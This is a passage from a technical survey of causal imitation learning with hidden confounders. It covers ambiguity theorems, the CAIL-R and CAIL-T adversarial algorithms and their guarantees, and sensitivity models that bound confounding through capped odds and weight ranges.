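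In the example with states B and C, the set contains the expert's policy and its opposite, so α = 0.5 and the guarantee is half the expert's reward. In the two-state example, suppose each action that matches the expert's gives a reward of 0.5. The four policies then have total rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Only one is optimal, so the formula gives a guarantee of 0.25, although the true average is 0.5.

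This keeps the imitator from always playing the worst policy in the set, but the guarantee is weak. Calculating α requires knowing the reward, and α can be tiny. If the second example had ten states in a row instead of two, the set would contain 1,024 policies and the formula would guarantee less than a thousandth of the expert's reward, although the average would still be half. The imitator must also keep the policy it randomly picks for the whole episode. Averaging the policies' action probabilities at each step generally gives a different policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

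### When contexts are more or less common at deployment

The ambiguity in the examples so far depends on the contexts being equally likely. Suppose instead that context 0 occurs 70 per cent of the time and context 1 occurs 30 per cent, both in the data and at deployment, and that the available actions are 0 and 1. An expert that matches its action to the context plays action 0 in 70 per cent of cases, and one that does the opposite plays it in 30 per cent. The imitator knows how common the contexts are, so it can tell which expert produced the data from how often action 0 appears.

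That inference fails if contexts may have been more or less common in the data than at deployment. For instance, a hospital's old records may come from a different mix of patients than it treats now. The table compares two experts whose data came from different mixes of contexts.

| | Matching expert | Opposing expert |
|---|---|---|
| Context 0 in the data | 70% | 30% |
| Context 1 in the data | 30% | 70% |
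| Action in context 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action in context 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded share of action 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Recorded share of action 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Value if matching pays 1 and opposing pays 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value if opposing pays 1 and matching pays 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two records are identical. An imitator that assumes the wrong case produced its record earns zero in every context, so its value at deployment is zero however often each context occurs.

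Tennenholtz and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem 2. It applies when there are at least as many contexts as actions, the context does not affect transitions, and the mix of contexts in the data is unknown. The proof pairs each action with a different context. One expert plays the action paired with the current context, and the other plays the next action in the list, going back to the first after the last. With suitable mixes of contexts, the two experts produce the same recorded data. Yet for each expert there is a reward function under which that expert is optimal and the other gets the lowest possible reward.

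Comparing whole episodes does not help if the context does not affect transitions. The context then affects the recorded data only through the expert's actions, so swapping the contexts' labels leaves the data unchanged. The imitator can learn that the expert behaved one way in some episodes and another way in the rest, but not which behaviour belongs to which context.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this with a simulated recommender system that shows users ten documents at a time. The expert saw twenty numbers describing each user, but the 100 recorded episodes omitted them. When the users in the data resembled those at deployment, the imitator achieved the optimal score. The score fell as the two populations became less alike, and when one was the mirror image of the other, the imitator learned a catastrophic policy. This policy still looked optimal on the data it was trained to match,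 so the training measure would not have revealed the failure. Tennenholtz and colleagues chose these populations to produce severe shifts and note that they are not necessarily realistic.

### When the reward ignores the context

If the context affects transitions but not the reward, every member of the ambiguity set earns at deployment exactly what the expert averaged in the data, whatever the reward function r is. This holds because a policy's value is then the sum of r(s, x) d(s, x) over states and actions, and every member has the same d(s, x) as the expert's data.

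In Theorem 3, Tennenholtz and colleagues state a stronger result, that every member of the set is optimal at deployment if the reward does not depend on the context and every context that occurs at deployment also occurs in the data. This holds if the distribution of contexts is the same in the data and at deployment, but can fail if it differs. The proof assumes that a policy matching the expert's average in the data is also optimal for the deployment distribution, which it need not be.

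In a hospital example, patients of types A and B recover only if treated, and a third type stays ill regardless. In the data, a quarter of patients are A, a quarter are B and half are incurable. The expert treats only A and B, so half of all patients receive treatment and recover. At deployment, 40 per cent are A, 50 per cent are B and 10 per cent are incurable. A policy that treats only B again treats half of all patients, all of whom recover, so it matches the recorded treatment and recovery rates exactly. But the expert would also treat A, which would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 90 per cent.

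This difficulty did not arise in their experiment, in which an agent crossed a 15 × 15 grid of four rooms to reach a goal while avoiding a mine. The data omitted the positions of the walls. Changing how often each arrangement of walls occurred made little difference to the imitator's score. Walls affect where the agent can move but not what it earns on arrival. If the goal is about equally reachable under every arrangement, matching the expert's old average score is also close to optimal for the new mix of arrangements.

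If the reward depends only slightly on the context, the shortfall from expert performance is limited. When the reward is always within ε of some reward that ignores the context, and the mix of contexts is unchanged, every member of the set performs within 2ε per step of the expert.

### If the expert rarely varies its actions

Positivity matters in Ruan and colleagues' proof because the expert's advantage comes from the actions that the imitator gives up. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the imitator gives up nothing by copying it. The hidden variable cannot influence the action in that state, so it is not a confounder there, and behaviour cloning is correct.

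Between these extremes, the possible loss depends on how often the expert departs from its usual action. If the expert takes one action 95 per cent of the time, an imitator that always takes that action loses at most 0.05 in immediate reward. An imitator whose performance is strictly below the expert's may therefore be only slightly worse, at least for a single decision.

Over many steps, the same 5 per cent can cause a large loss. Suppose the expert receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9, and there is also a dead end where every reward is 0. In the worst environment, the imitator falls into the dead end whenever the expert would have departed from its usual action. The imitator's value V satisfies V = 0.95 (1 + 0.9 V), so V is about 6.6, a loss of roughly a third. The demonstrations would look the same if the departures were random errors unrelated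 to anything else, but then the imitator would lose nothing.

### If the confounding has limits

The worst-case environment requires an extreme form of confounding. In a clinic with two treatments, each treatment would have to be useless for exactly the patients who did not receive it, and the wrong choice would have to put a patient in the worst condition on record. A doctor may know that this is impossible, but not from the demonstrations alone, because the theorem holds for every record that satisfies positivity. In Zhang and colleagues' account of practical imitability, by contrast, particular frequencies in the data could rule out the environments in which imitation fails.

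Even a loose limit on how much the odds of each context differ between the data and deployment can rule out a wrong explanation of the demonstrations. In the example with matching and opposing experts, suppose context 0 occurs 70% of the time at deployment, so its odds are 7 to 3. The opposing expert could have produced the record only if those odds were 3 to 7 in the data, a difference of a factor of about 5.4. A designer who knows that the odds changed by less than a factor of five can therefore rule out the opposing expert. But if the contexts are equally common at deployment, either expert could have produced the record only if the odds changed by the same factor, about 2.3, so no limit on the size of the change can distinguish them. Tennenholtz and colleagues analyse a limit of this kind on the odds of each context.

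An imitator can also do better if the hidden variable lasts and leaves traces. Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studies imitators that cannot see the context but can infer it from an episode's history. Such an imitator may do badly at first and match the expert later. Methods that practise in the environment did better at this because they learn to recover from their own early mistakes. Methods that train only on a fixed record treat their own past actions as if the expert had chosen them, and in several control tasks they did worse with the history than without it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also uses the history to infer what the expert saw, but works from a fixed set of demonstrations. Neither approach contradicts Ruan and colleagues, whose hidden variable starts afresh at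 every step.

### If the imitator need not match the expert everywhere

Both impossibility results show only that expert performance cannot be guaranteed. A single compatible environment where an imitator performs worse than the expert defeats the guarantee, even if that environment is very unlikely. The theorems assign no probabilities to environments, so they do not imply that imitation usually fails. They also do not rule out weaker guarantees, such as a lower bound on performance that exceeds a known minimum.

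The worst environments remain possible even if we assume that the expert acts optimally on everything it sees. The lock-like environment satisfies this assumption, because the expert there always plays the one action that earns a reward. The assumption does exclude environments where an imitator beats the expert, like the one worth 8.1 in the earlier calculation. If the expert sees more than the imitator and uses all of it optimally, the imitator can at best tie with it.

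In practice, experts may also lack the hidden information. In the robot mazes of Tagor and colleagues, some imitators slightly outperformed the expert. The disturbances were hidden from every agent, including the expert, which limited the expert's own success rate to 87.6 per cent even in the medium-sized maze. Tagor and colleagues suggest that the imitators did better because their training averaged over the disturbances, making their policies slightly more robust.

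## Imitation when only the reward or only the dynamics is confounded

In the environment where every imitator fails in Ruan and colleagues' Theorem 1, a wrong action earns nothing and also leads to the worst state. Many hidden variables can affect only the reward or only the next state. For example, if a car's passenger is prone to motion sickness, hard braking is worse than the record suggests, but the cars end up in the same places. If an experienced nurse is on duty, a patient may respond better to a drug, but the reward for a stable patient is the same.

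Ruan and colleagues give one algorithm, CAIL-R, for confounded rewards with unconfounded transitions, and another, CAIL-T, for the reverse. The demonstrations do not show which case applies, so the designer needs outside knowledge to choose between them.

### Imitation as a game

Both algorithms extend generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). GAIL is a game between a policy and a classifier. The classifier D looks at a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. It tries to maximise

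average of log D(s, x) over the expert's pairs + average of log(1 − D(s, x)) over the imitator's pairs

Training the policy to minimize this quantity amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D(s, x)) as the reward. The reward is higher for actions that the classifier rates as more likely to be the expert's. (Ho and Ermon reverse the classifier's labels, but the method is the same.) When the best possible classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, the imitator takes each action in each state as often as the expert does.

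The classifier stands in for an adversary that chooses the reward function. Without confounding, the imitator wants to solve

ν* = min over π, max over R, of Σ R(s, x) [ P(x | s) ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s) ]

where ρ and ρ_π are the discounted numbers of visits that the expert and the imitator make to each state. The imitator picks a policy, and the adversary picks the candidate reward under which that policy falls furthest behind the expert. If ν* is zero or less, the imitator does at least as well as the expert under every candidate. An exact copy of the expert makes every bracket zero, so without confounding ν* is never positive.

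Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never got above 60 per cent. But GAIL has to run its policy in the environment about as much as a learner that is given the rewards.

When the reward is confounded, the expert and the imitator no longer have the same reward function. GAIL can therefore produce an imitator whose behavior the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's but that still receives less reward, as it would in the two-armed example.

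### Confounded rewards

If the transitions are unconfounded, the learner can estimate them from the demonstrations and work out how often any policy visits each state. Only the reward is uncertain. The expert's return depends on the recorded mean reward R̃:

expert's return = Σ R̃(s, x) P(x | s) ρ(s)

The imitator's return depends on R, the mean reward if someone imposes the action. By the no-assumption bound, R(s, x) can be as low as R̃(s, x) P(x | s). The imitator is therefore sure only of

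imitator's return ≥ Σ R̃(s, x) P(x | s) π(x | s) ρ_π(s)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Ruan and colleagues' program for this case:

ν* = min over π, max over R̃, of Σ R̃(s, x) P(x | s) [ ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s) ]

P(x | s) multiplies both terms. In the expert's term it is how often the expert takes the action, while in the imitator's term it is the share of cases in which the data show the action's reward.

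CAIL-R puts this weight into GAIL. It needs an estimate of P(x | s), and then it repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of state-action pairs from the demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and collect its state-action pairs.
3. Train the classifier to tell the two batches apart, weighting each of the imitator's pairs by P(x | s).
4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using −P(x | s) log(1 − D(s, x)) as the reward.

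Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to each of two actions, and the expert takes the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. GAIL would give both actions a reward of 0.69, while CAIL-R would give the first 0.55 and the second 0.14.

CAIL-R favours the expert's most common action more strongly than the expert does. For a single decision, P(x) log(1 + 1/π(x)) is equal for all actions at the game's equilibrium. If the expert takes action A 75 per cent of the time and B otherwise, CAIL-R takes A about 88 per cent of the time. Suppose both actions have a recorded mean reward of 1. In the worst environment, the expert earns 1, behaviour cloning earns 0.63, CAIL-R earns 0.69, and always playing A, which is the policy with the best worst case, earns 0.75.

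The weight also depends on how finely the record divides the actions. If a driver brakes 60 per cent of the time, braking has a weight of 0.6. Splitting braking into three equally common levels cuts the weight of each to 0.2, even if the three have similar effects. The method is therefore best suited to a few clearly different actions.

### Confounded transitions

When the hidden variable affects the next state but not the reward, R equals R̃ and only the transitions are uncertain. A transition function T is allowed if, for every state and action, its probabilities add up to one and each lies within the no-assumption bounds, whose lower end is T̃(s, x, s′) P(x | s).

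Each allowed T implies a different number of visits to each state for the same policy. For a given policy and reward, Ruan and colleagues look for the allowed T that makes Σ R(s, x) π(x | s) ρ_π(s) smallest, where the visits have to satisfy

ρ_π(s) = P(s) + γ Σ T(s′, x, s) π(x | s′) ρ_π(s′)

Here P(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum runs over all earlier states s′ and actions x. The equation means that every visit to s is either a start or an arrival from an earlier state.

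The search, which Ruan and colleagues call a heuristic, ranks the next states by their value under the current policy, gives every state except the worst its minimum probability, and assigns the remaining probability to the worst. The ranking depends on the transition probabilities, so the search alternates between updating the ranking and updating the probabilities.

For example, a patient is either stable, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or unstable, which gives 0. Doctors treat 80 per cent of stable patients, and 90 per cent of those treated stay stable, compared with 50 per cent of those untreated. They treat 90 per cent of unstable patients, and 60 per cent of those treated recover, compared with 20 per cent of those untreated. Under a policy of always treating, the probability of staying stable could be as low as 0.72, and the probability of recovering as low as 0.54. For a patient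 who starts out stable, with γ = 0.9, the doctors' return is 7.9. Always treating would return 8.8 if the recorded rates for treated patients held for everyone, but 7.0 in the worst case, where both probabilities are at their lowest.

CAIL-T builds this search into the game:

1. Take a batch of state-action pairs from the demonstrations.
2. Find the worst allowed transitions for the current policy, and simulate the policy under them.
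3. Train the classifier to tell the two batches apart, without weights.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning under the same transitions, using −log(1 − D(s, x)) as the reward, and start again.

The classifier needs no weights because the pessimism is already in the simulated trajectories. Those trajectories come from a model, whereas GAIL collects them in the real environment. A learner that can act in the real environment observes where its own actions lead, so the transitions are not confounded for it. It might still fail to match the expert's visits, but the classifier would detect that. CAIL-T is for tasks like intensive care, where the policy cannot be trained in the real environment.

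### The driving and intensive-care tests

In the driving test of CAIL-R, the state contains the speeds of the learner's car and the car in front and the distance between them. The learner can accelerate or slow down. The hidden variable is something the human driver can see, such as a slippery road, and it affects a reward that combines safety, comfort and efficiency. No set of recorded variables satisfies the π-backdoor criterion. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and CAIL-R all choose from the same class of policies. Ruan and colleagues averaged returns over 100 trajectories, and CAIL-R consistently did better than the other two. They report the results as learning curves without a table of numbers, and do not say whether CAIL-R matched the driver.

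The example only loosely fits the assumption that the transitions are unconfounded. A slippery road changes how far a braking car travels, so it would normally confound the transitions too, in which case Theorem 1 applies.

Ruan and colleagues test CAIL-T on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The state describes the patient's condition, for example whether the heart rate has been high for a long time. The action is whether to give a drug, and the reward represents the doctor's goal, such as keeping the patient alive. Hidden variables might include the patient's socioeconomic status or the experience of the staff. They report that CAIL-T had the highest expected return, and that cloning and inverse reinforcement learning performed worse than the doctors. They again show the results in a chart without giving the numbers.

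This result is hard to interpret. Nobody can treat the same patients again, and the record shows the consequences of the imitator's choice only where it agrees with the doctor's, so a simulator has to supply the rest. If the simulator used the recorded transition frequencies, cloning would match the doctors almost exactly, because it would take the same actions equally often and reach the same states. Cloning did not match them, so either somebody added confounding to the simulator or the cloned policy was a poor estimate. The paper does not say which. If somebody added confounding, the ranking of the methods reflects that confounding, which may be nothing like the confounding in the hospital.

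Testing on held-out patients would not reveal whether a confounder had misled the imitation method. Tagor and colleagues found in their robot mazes that such methods appeared to work as long as the test conditions matched the demonstrations. The records can still be used to compute a range for each policy's return from the allowed transitions, and the lower end of that range would be a meaningful result. However, this requires the hidden variable to be memoryless, and socioeconomic status is not, because it stays the same throughout a patient's stay.

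### When the guarantee applies

Ruan and colleagues write in their abstract that the algorithms find policies "guaranteed to achieve expert performance", but Theorems 2 and 3 provide that guarantee only when ν* is zero or less. Ruan and colleagues do not work out in general when this condition holds. The following derivation is not in their paper, but it needs only their formula for confounded rewards.

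1. Suppose the family of candidate rewards includes a positive constant c, so that every action in every state has a recorded mean reward of c.
2. The expert's visits add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so its return is c / (1 − γ).
3. The imitator's guaranteed return is c Σ ρ_π(s) Σ P(x | s) π(x | s), where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions.
4. The inner sum is an average of the expert's action probabilities. It cannot exceed p, the highest probability that the expert gives to any action in any state.
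5. The imitator's visits also add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so it falls behind by at least c (1 − p) / (1 − γ).

If the expert's action is never certain given the recorded state, p is below 1 and ν* is positive, whatever policy the imitator chooses. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the shortfall is at least 1 out of 10. The imitator can avoid this shortfall only if it starts and remains in states where the expert always takes the same action.

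A constant reward in the demonstrations describes only what the expert's choices earned. The actions the expert passed over could still have earned nothing, so the constant reward does not show that all actions are equally good.

Leaving constants out of the family of reward functions is not enough. Suppose that only one state-action pair gives a reward, and the family allows it to be any pair. To be safe, the imitator would have to take each action in each state as often as the expert visited that state. With two actions, this is impossible because it requires twice as many steps as the imitator has.

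For CAIL-R, Ruan and colleagues use all real-valued functions of the state and action, and penalize some of them. That family contains every positive constant, so it fails the condition in Theorem 2 if the expert is never certain. This failure is not visible during training. The paper also uses the symbol ν* for the value of the classifier game, but that value is a sum of logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is never positive, however badly the imitator does.

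The condition can hold when the family is small. Ruan and colleagues publish the frequencies for a test process with two states and two actions, where almost all the reward comes from playing action 1 in state 0. With γ = 0.9, the expert's return is 2.63. Playing action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1 guarantees a return of 2.81, so ν* is about −0.18 if this reward is the only candidate. This policy loses almost nothing in state 0, because the expert's other action there earned almost nothing. It also moves from state 1 to state 0 on 68 per cent of attempts, compared with 58 per cent for the expert. If the same process gave a reward of 1 at every step, the expert's return would be 10 and no policy could guarantee more than about 6.

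Finding the policy that guarantees 2.81 requires knowing where the reward is, which the demonstrations do not show. The guarantee for CAIL-R therefore depends on a restricted reward family, which someone has to justify with information from outside the data.

CAIL-T has a similar problem, but with different rewards. A constant reward c is harmless, because the imitator and the expert both earn c / (1 − γ) under any transitions. The problem arises when the reward depends only on the state, for example on whether the patient is stable. The action then earns nothing by itself, and in the worst environment the imitator goes to the worst state whenever the expert would have acted differently. ν* is positive if every combination of action and next state has a positive probability in the record and some states are worth more to the expert than others, as in the example with stable and unstable patients.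 If the reward instead depends only on the action, the imitator can ignore the state and play each action with the expert's overall frequency. It then earns the same as the expert, however confounded the transitions are.

The measured gains are consistent with this, because a method can beat cloning and GAIL in a harsh environment and still perform well below the expert, as in Ruan and colleagues' example with both kinds of confounding. The experiments are some evidence that pessimism helps in the environments tested, but they do not show that ν* was zero or less in the driving or hospital tests.

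### Later work

Researchers from the same group have since cited the two algorithms but have not tested them on harder tasks. Tagor and colleagues count them among the causal methods that suit only short tasks with few variables. Their comparison includes Causal GAIL, an earlier algorithm that applies GAIL to variables chosen from a causal diagram, but not CAIL-R or CAIL-T. The same is true of Tagor, Li and Bareinboim's benchmark in *CILBench*.

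Causal GAIL's results are still a reason for concern about CAIL-R and CAIL-T, which train in the same adversarial way. Causal GAIL succeeded 74.1 per cent of the time in the medium robot maze but only 7.3 per cent in the large one, a much steeper fall than the expert's, and it never succeeded with the humanoid robot. Tagor and colleagues attribute this to the training method, because the policy has to find the whole route by chance before it can learn anything from the classifier about the later parts.

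Other researchers have tried to recover the expert's policy instead of preparing for the worst case. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) lets a hidden variable affect actions over several steps and searches the earlier states for valid instruments. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* lets a confounder that the expert sees affect the reward, while a second confounder, which nobody sees, directly affects only states and actions. In its airline example, the unseen confounder is fluctuating operating costs, which change the final ticket price after the expert has set the profit margin. When only the unseen confounder is present, the transitions are confounded, which is the case CAIL-T addresses with bounds.

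## Limiting how strongly the confounder can affect one decision

In the 60 per cent example, where half of the cases got the action, the no-assumption bounds are 0.30 and 0.80. The lower bound assumes that every case the expert passed over would have failed if given the action, and the upper bound assumes that every one would have succeeded. Hidden information seldom lets an expert sort cases that well. A sensitivity model rules out these extremes by capping how much a hidden confounder can change the odds of an action.

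The idea goes back to the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between the two. Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959, calculating that if smoking were harmless, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The data could not rule out such a predisposition, but it seemed unlikely. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) describes their reply as the first formal sensitivity analysis of an observational study.

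### Two ways to cap the odds

The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2. O(s, u) denotes the odds given the recorded state s and the hidden value u, calculated from the true propensity. O(s) denotes the odds given the recorded state alone, calculated from the nominal propensity.

Rosenbaum's model, from 1987, compares two cases with the same recorded state but different hidden values u and u′:

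1/Γ ≤ O(s, u) / O(s, u′) ≤ Γ

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, compares each case with the average for its state:

1/Γ ≤ O(s, u) / O(s) ≤ Γ

In both versions, Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Neither limits the number of hidden variables or the strength of their effect on the outcome. Rosenbaum's version suits studies that match similar people in pairs. It can also be read as a regression in which the log odds equal a term for the recorded state plus log Γ times some function of u that stays between 0 and 1. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) gives this reading as the version's main appeal. The marginal version suits importance weighting, because the record supplies O(s).

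At the same Γ, the marginal model allows more confounding than Rosenbaum's model. If half of the cases get the action, the nominal odds are 1, and at Γ = 2 the marginal model lets the true odds run from 1/2 to 2. The odds of two cases can then differ by a factor of four, which Rosenbaum's model allows only if Γ is at least 4. Rosenbaum's model at Γ also implies the marginal model at Γ, because the nominal odds lie between the lowest and highest true odds, so no case can be further from the nominal odds than the two extremes are from each other. Zhao and colleagues prove both relations, the second for propensities that are consistent with the record. Rosenbaum's model is therefore the stricter one at equal Γ when inconsistent propensities are excluded, although Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the two models incomparable in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*.

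For a success-or-failure outcome, *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) gives a formula for Rosenbaum-type bounds in which the odds of success among the unseen cases must be within a factor of Γ of the recorded odds. In the 60 per cent example the recorded odds are 1.5, so at Γ = 2 the unseen odds are between 0.75 and 3, and the unseen success rate is between 0.43 and 0.75. Averaging this with the recorded half's rate of 0.6 gives an overall success rate between 0.514 and 0.675. The marginal model gives 0.45 to 0.70 at Γ = 2, and 0.517 to 0.659 at Γ = √2.

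### From the cap to a range of weights

Importance weighting counts each recorded use of an action 1/P times, where P is its propensity. Let W̃ be the nominal weight and W the true one. A weight minus one is the inverse of the odds:

W − 1 = (1 − P(x | s, u)) / P(x | s, u) = 1 / O(s, u)

The marginal model lets the odds move by a factor of at most Γ in either direction, so W − 1 can move by the same factor from W̃ − 1. Adding one back gives

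1 + (W̃ − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(W̃ − 1)

A case that was certain to get the action represents only itself, so its weight is 1. The interval of possible weights is wider for rarer actions. At Γ = 2, the weights range from 1.06 to 1.22 for an action the expert takes 90 per cent of the time, and from 5.5 to 19 for an action the expert takes 10 per cent of the time.

In the running example W̃ = 2, so at Γ = 2 the weights run from 1.5 to 3. Of the 100 cases, 30 are recorded successes and 20 are recorded failures. How narrow the bounds are depends on the other constraints on the weights.

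1. With no other condition, the weighted successes divided by 100 range from 30 × 1.5 / 100 = 0.45 to 30 × 3 / 100 = 0.90. The upper end is worse than the no-assumption bound.
2. Zhao and colleagues and Kallus and Zhou normalise, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100. The lowest value gives successes 1.5 and failures 3, for 45 / (45 + 60) = 0.43. The highest gives successes 3 and failures 1.5, for 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75.
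3. The weights should also add up to 100, because the 50 recorded cases stand for all 100. If successes get 1.5, they use up 45, which leaves 55 for the failures, or 2.75 each. That is within the interval, so the lower bound is 0.45. For the upper bound, giving successes 3 would leave only 0.5 for each failure, which is too little. Failures must get at least 1.5 each, or 30 in total, which leaves 70 for the successes and a bound of 0.70.

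The weights have to add up to the number of cases because a case with a true propensity of 1/3 gets the action a third of the time and then counts three times, so on average it counts once. The normalised bounds break this rule. In the record, 50 of 100 cases got the action, but the weights add up to 105 at 0.43 and 120 at 0.75, as if 50 of 105 or 50 of 120 cases had got it.

### The extra condition holds in every state

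With more than one recorded state, the weights must have the correct average within each state, not just overall. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that ignoring this requirement can make the bounds too wide by an arbitrarily large amount.

Suppose two states are equally common, and the expert takes the action in half the cases in each. Every recorded use succeeds in the first state and fails in the second. At Γ = 2, normalising the weights over the whole record allows any success rate from 1/3 to 2/3, because the weights can make the first state look rarer or more common than it is. Since the record shows how common each state is, we can instead require the weights to average 2 in each state, which makes the success rate exactly 0.5.

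In Dorn and Guo's example, a recorded variable is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the outcome equals that variable plus noise of standard deviation 1. At Γ = 2, the sharp range for the mean outcome is −0.27 to 0.27 for any σ. The normalised range is wider by a factor of at least √(σ² + 1), so when σ = 3 it extends at least 0.85 on either side of zero.

Bounds that are too wide can make a study look fragile by failing to show a benefit at a small Γ, even when tighter bounds would show one. Kallus and Zhou prove that their bounds are sharp, but only relative to a set of weights that need not satisfy the condition in each state. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) call Kallus and Zhou's bounds loose and say that they lead to overly conservative policies.

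### Quantiles and tail averages

When rewards are graded, the worst case still uses only the two extreme weights. For the lower bound, Dorn and Guo rank the rewards recorded for an action in a given state. The lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of them get the largest weight and the rest get the smallest. At Γ = 2 and W̃ = 2, a third of the recorded cases get a weight of 3 and two thirds get 1.5, which gives the required average of 2. The cutoff is at the same quantile in every state, whatever the propensity there, because it depends only on Γ.

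Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, turn this into a formula for the cases where the expert did something else:

lowest mean reward of the unseen cases = (1/Γ) · recorded mean + (1 − 1/Γ) · mean of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of recorded rewards

The upper bound uses the highest rewards. In finance, this kind of tail average is called the conditional value at risk. In the running example, the lowest third of the recorded outcomes are all failures and the highest third are all successes. The unseen success rate lies between 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. Averaging each bound with the recorded success rate of 0.6 gives 0.45 and 0.70 again.

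The formula works because, by Bayes' rule, the cap on the odds implies that any outcome is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common among the unseen cases as among the recorded ones. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) states the marginal model in this form.

The range now depends on the spread of the rewards as well as their mean. If the recorded rewards were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in equal numbers, the no-assumption bounds would still be 0.30 to 0.80, but the sharp range at Γ = 2 would narrow from 0.45–0.70 to 0.525–0.675. Recorded variables that predict the outcome well reduce the spread within each state, so they narrow the range even if they don't explain the expert's choices. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from its own formulas. Dorn and Guo point out that if the state and action predict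 the outcome perfectly, the effect is identified however large Γ is.

That last result shows that a finite Γ is a strong assumption, because it implies that the unseen cases can have only outcomes that also appear in the record. In the two-armed example, every recorded reward is 1, so any finite Γ gives "always play arm 1" a value of exactly 1, although its true value is 0.5. The hidden bit completely determined the expert's action in that example, which corresponds to an infinite Γ, and this can't be detected from the record. The environment in Ruan and colleagues' theorem, where every imitator fails, has the same feature.

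In practice, an analyst has to estimate the cutoff from data. The tail average is the largest value, over all cutoffs c, of

c − (Γ + 1) · mean of max(c − Y, 0)

so a wrong cutoff can only lower it. The bound is then too cautious but still valid. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.5 instead of 0 moves the lower bound from 0.45 to 0.425. Dorn and Guo saw this pattern in 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, where a poor model of the quantiles made the ranges too wide and not too narrow. Random sampling error is a separate problem. With a correct quantile model, their nominal 90 per cent confidence intervals covered the full range only about 85 per cent of the time.

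### Comparing two actions

No-assumption bounds from a single confounded record can never prove that one action is strictly better than another, but adding a cap on the odds sometimes makes this possible. Suppose the other 50 cases in the running example all got a second action and 10 of them succeeded. At Γ = 2, the sharp range is 0.45 to 0.70 for the first action and 0.15 to 0.30 for the second. The first action's advantage is therefore between 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 and 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

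Subtracting the ranges gives a sharp result only if a single environment can be the worst for one action and the best for the other. Dorn and Guo prove that this is always possible in the marginal model. For Rosenbaum's model, Yadlowsky and colleagues need a symmetry assumption about the two outcomes. Without it, their range for the difference is valid but may be wider than necessary.

### Is a cap on every case plausible?

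Both models apply the cap to every case, so a few exceptions can force Γ up for everyone. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, give the example of a normally distributed hidden variable U that multiplies the odds of treatment by e^(δU). If δ is small, the odds hardly change for most people, but U has no upper limit, so no finite Γ covers everyone. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, simulate a hidden variable, such as motivation, that affects enrolment in job training mainly for people with time to attend. The cap needed to cover everyone rises to 19, far above the value that would suit most people.

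The objection is weaker for coarse outcomes. Zhao and colleagues state the cap for the outcome that the action would produce, which averages over everyone with the same outcome, so the bounds do not need the cap to hold for each hidden value u. When the outcome is success or failure, each state has only two groups, the cases that would succeed under the action and the cases that would fail. At Γ = 2 in the running example, the expert must have given the action to between a third and two thirds of each group, but may have been certain about any individual. This is enough to recover the sharp range. The 30 recorded successes are at most two thirds of all potential successes, so there are at least 45 potential successes. The 20 recorded failures are at most two thirds of all potential failures, so there are at least 30 potential failures, and hence at most 70 potential successes. In the bell-curve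 example with δ = 1, if success simply meant that U was positive, a cap of about 2.1 would be enough.

The objection still applies when outcomes are finely graded and closely track the hidden variable. The cap must also hold in every recorded state, including unusual ones, so an analyst who expects severe confounding in only a few states needs a different limit.

### Limits that express other beliefs

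**Confounding in exceptional cases.** Kallus and Zhou keep the interval for each weight and add a budget for the average distance between true and nominal weights. This suits cases where a doctor mostly follows the chart but reacts strongly to a risk factor in a small hidden subgroup of patients. In the running example, suppose the budget is 0.3 and the weights must add up to 100. The weight on successes can then move from 2 only as far as 1.75 or 2.25, and the range narrows to 0.525–0.675.

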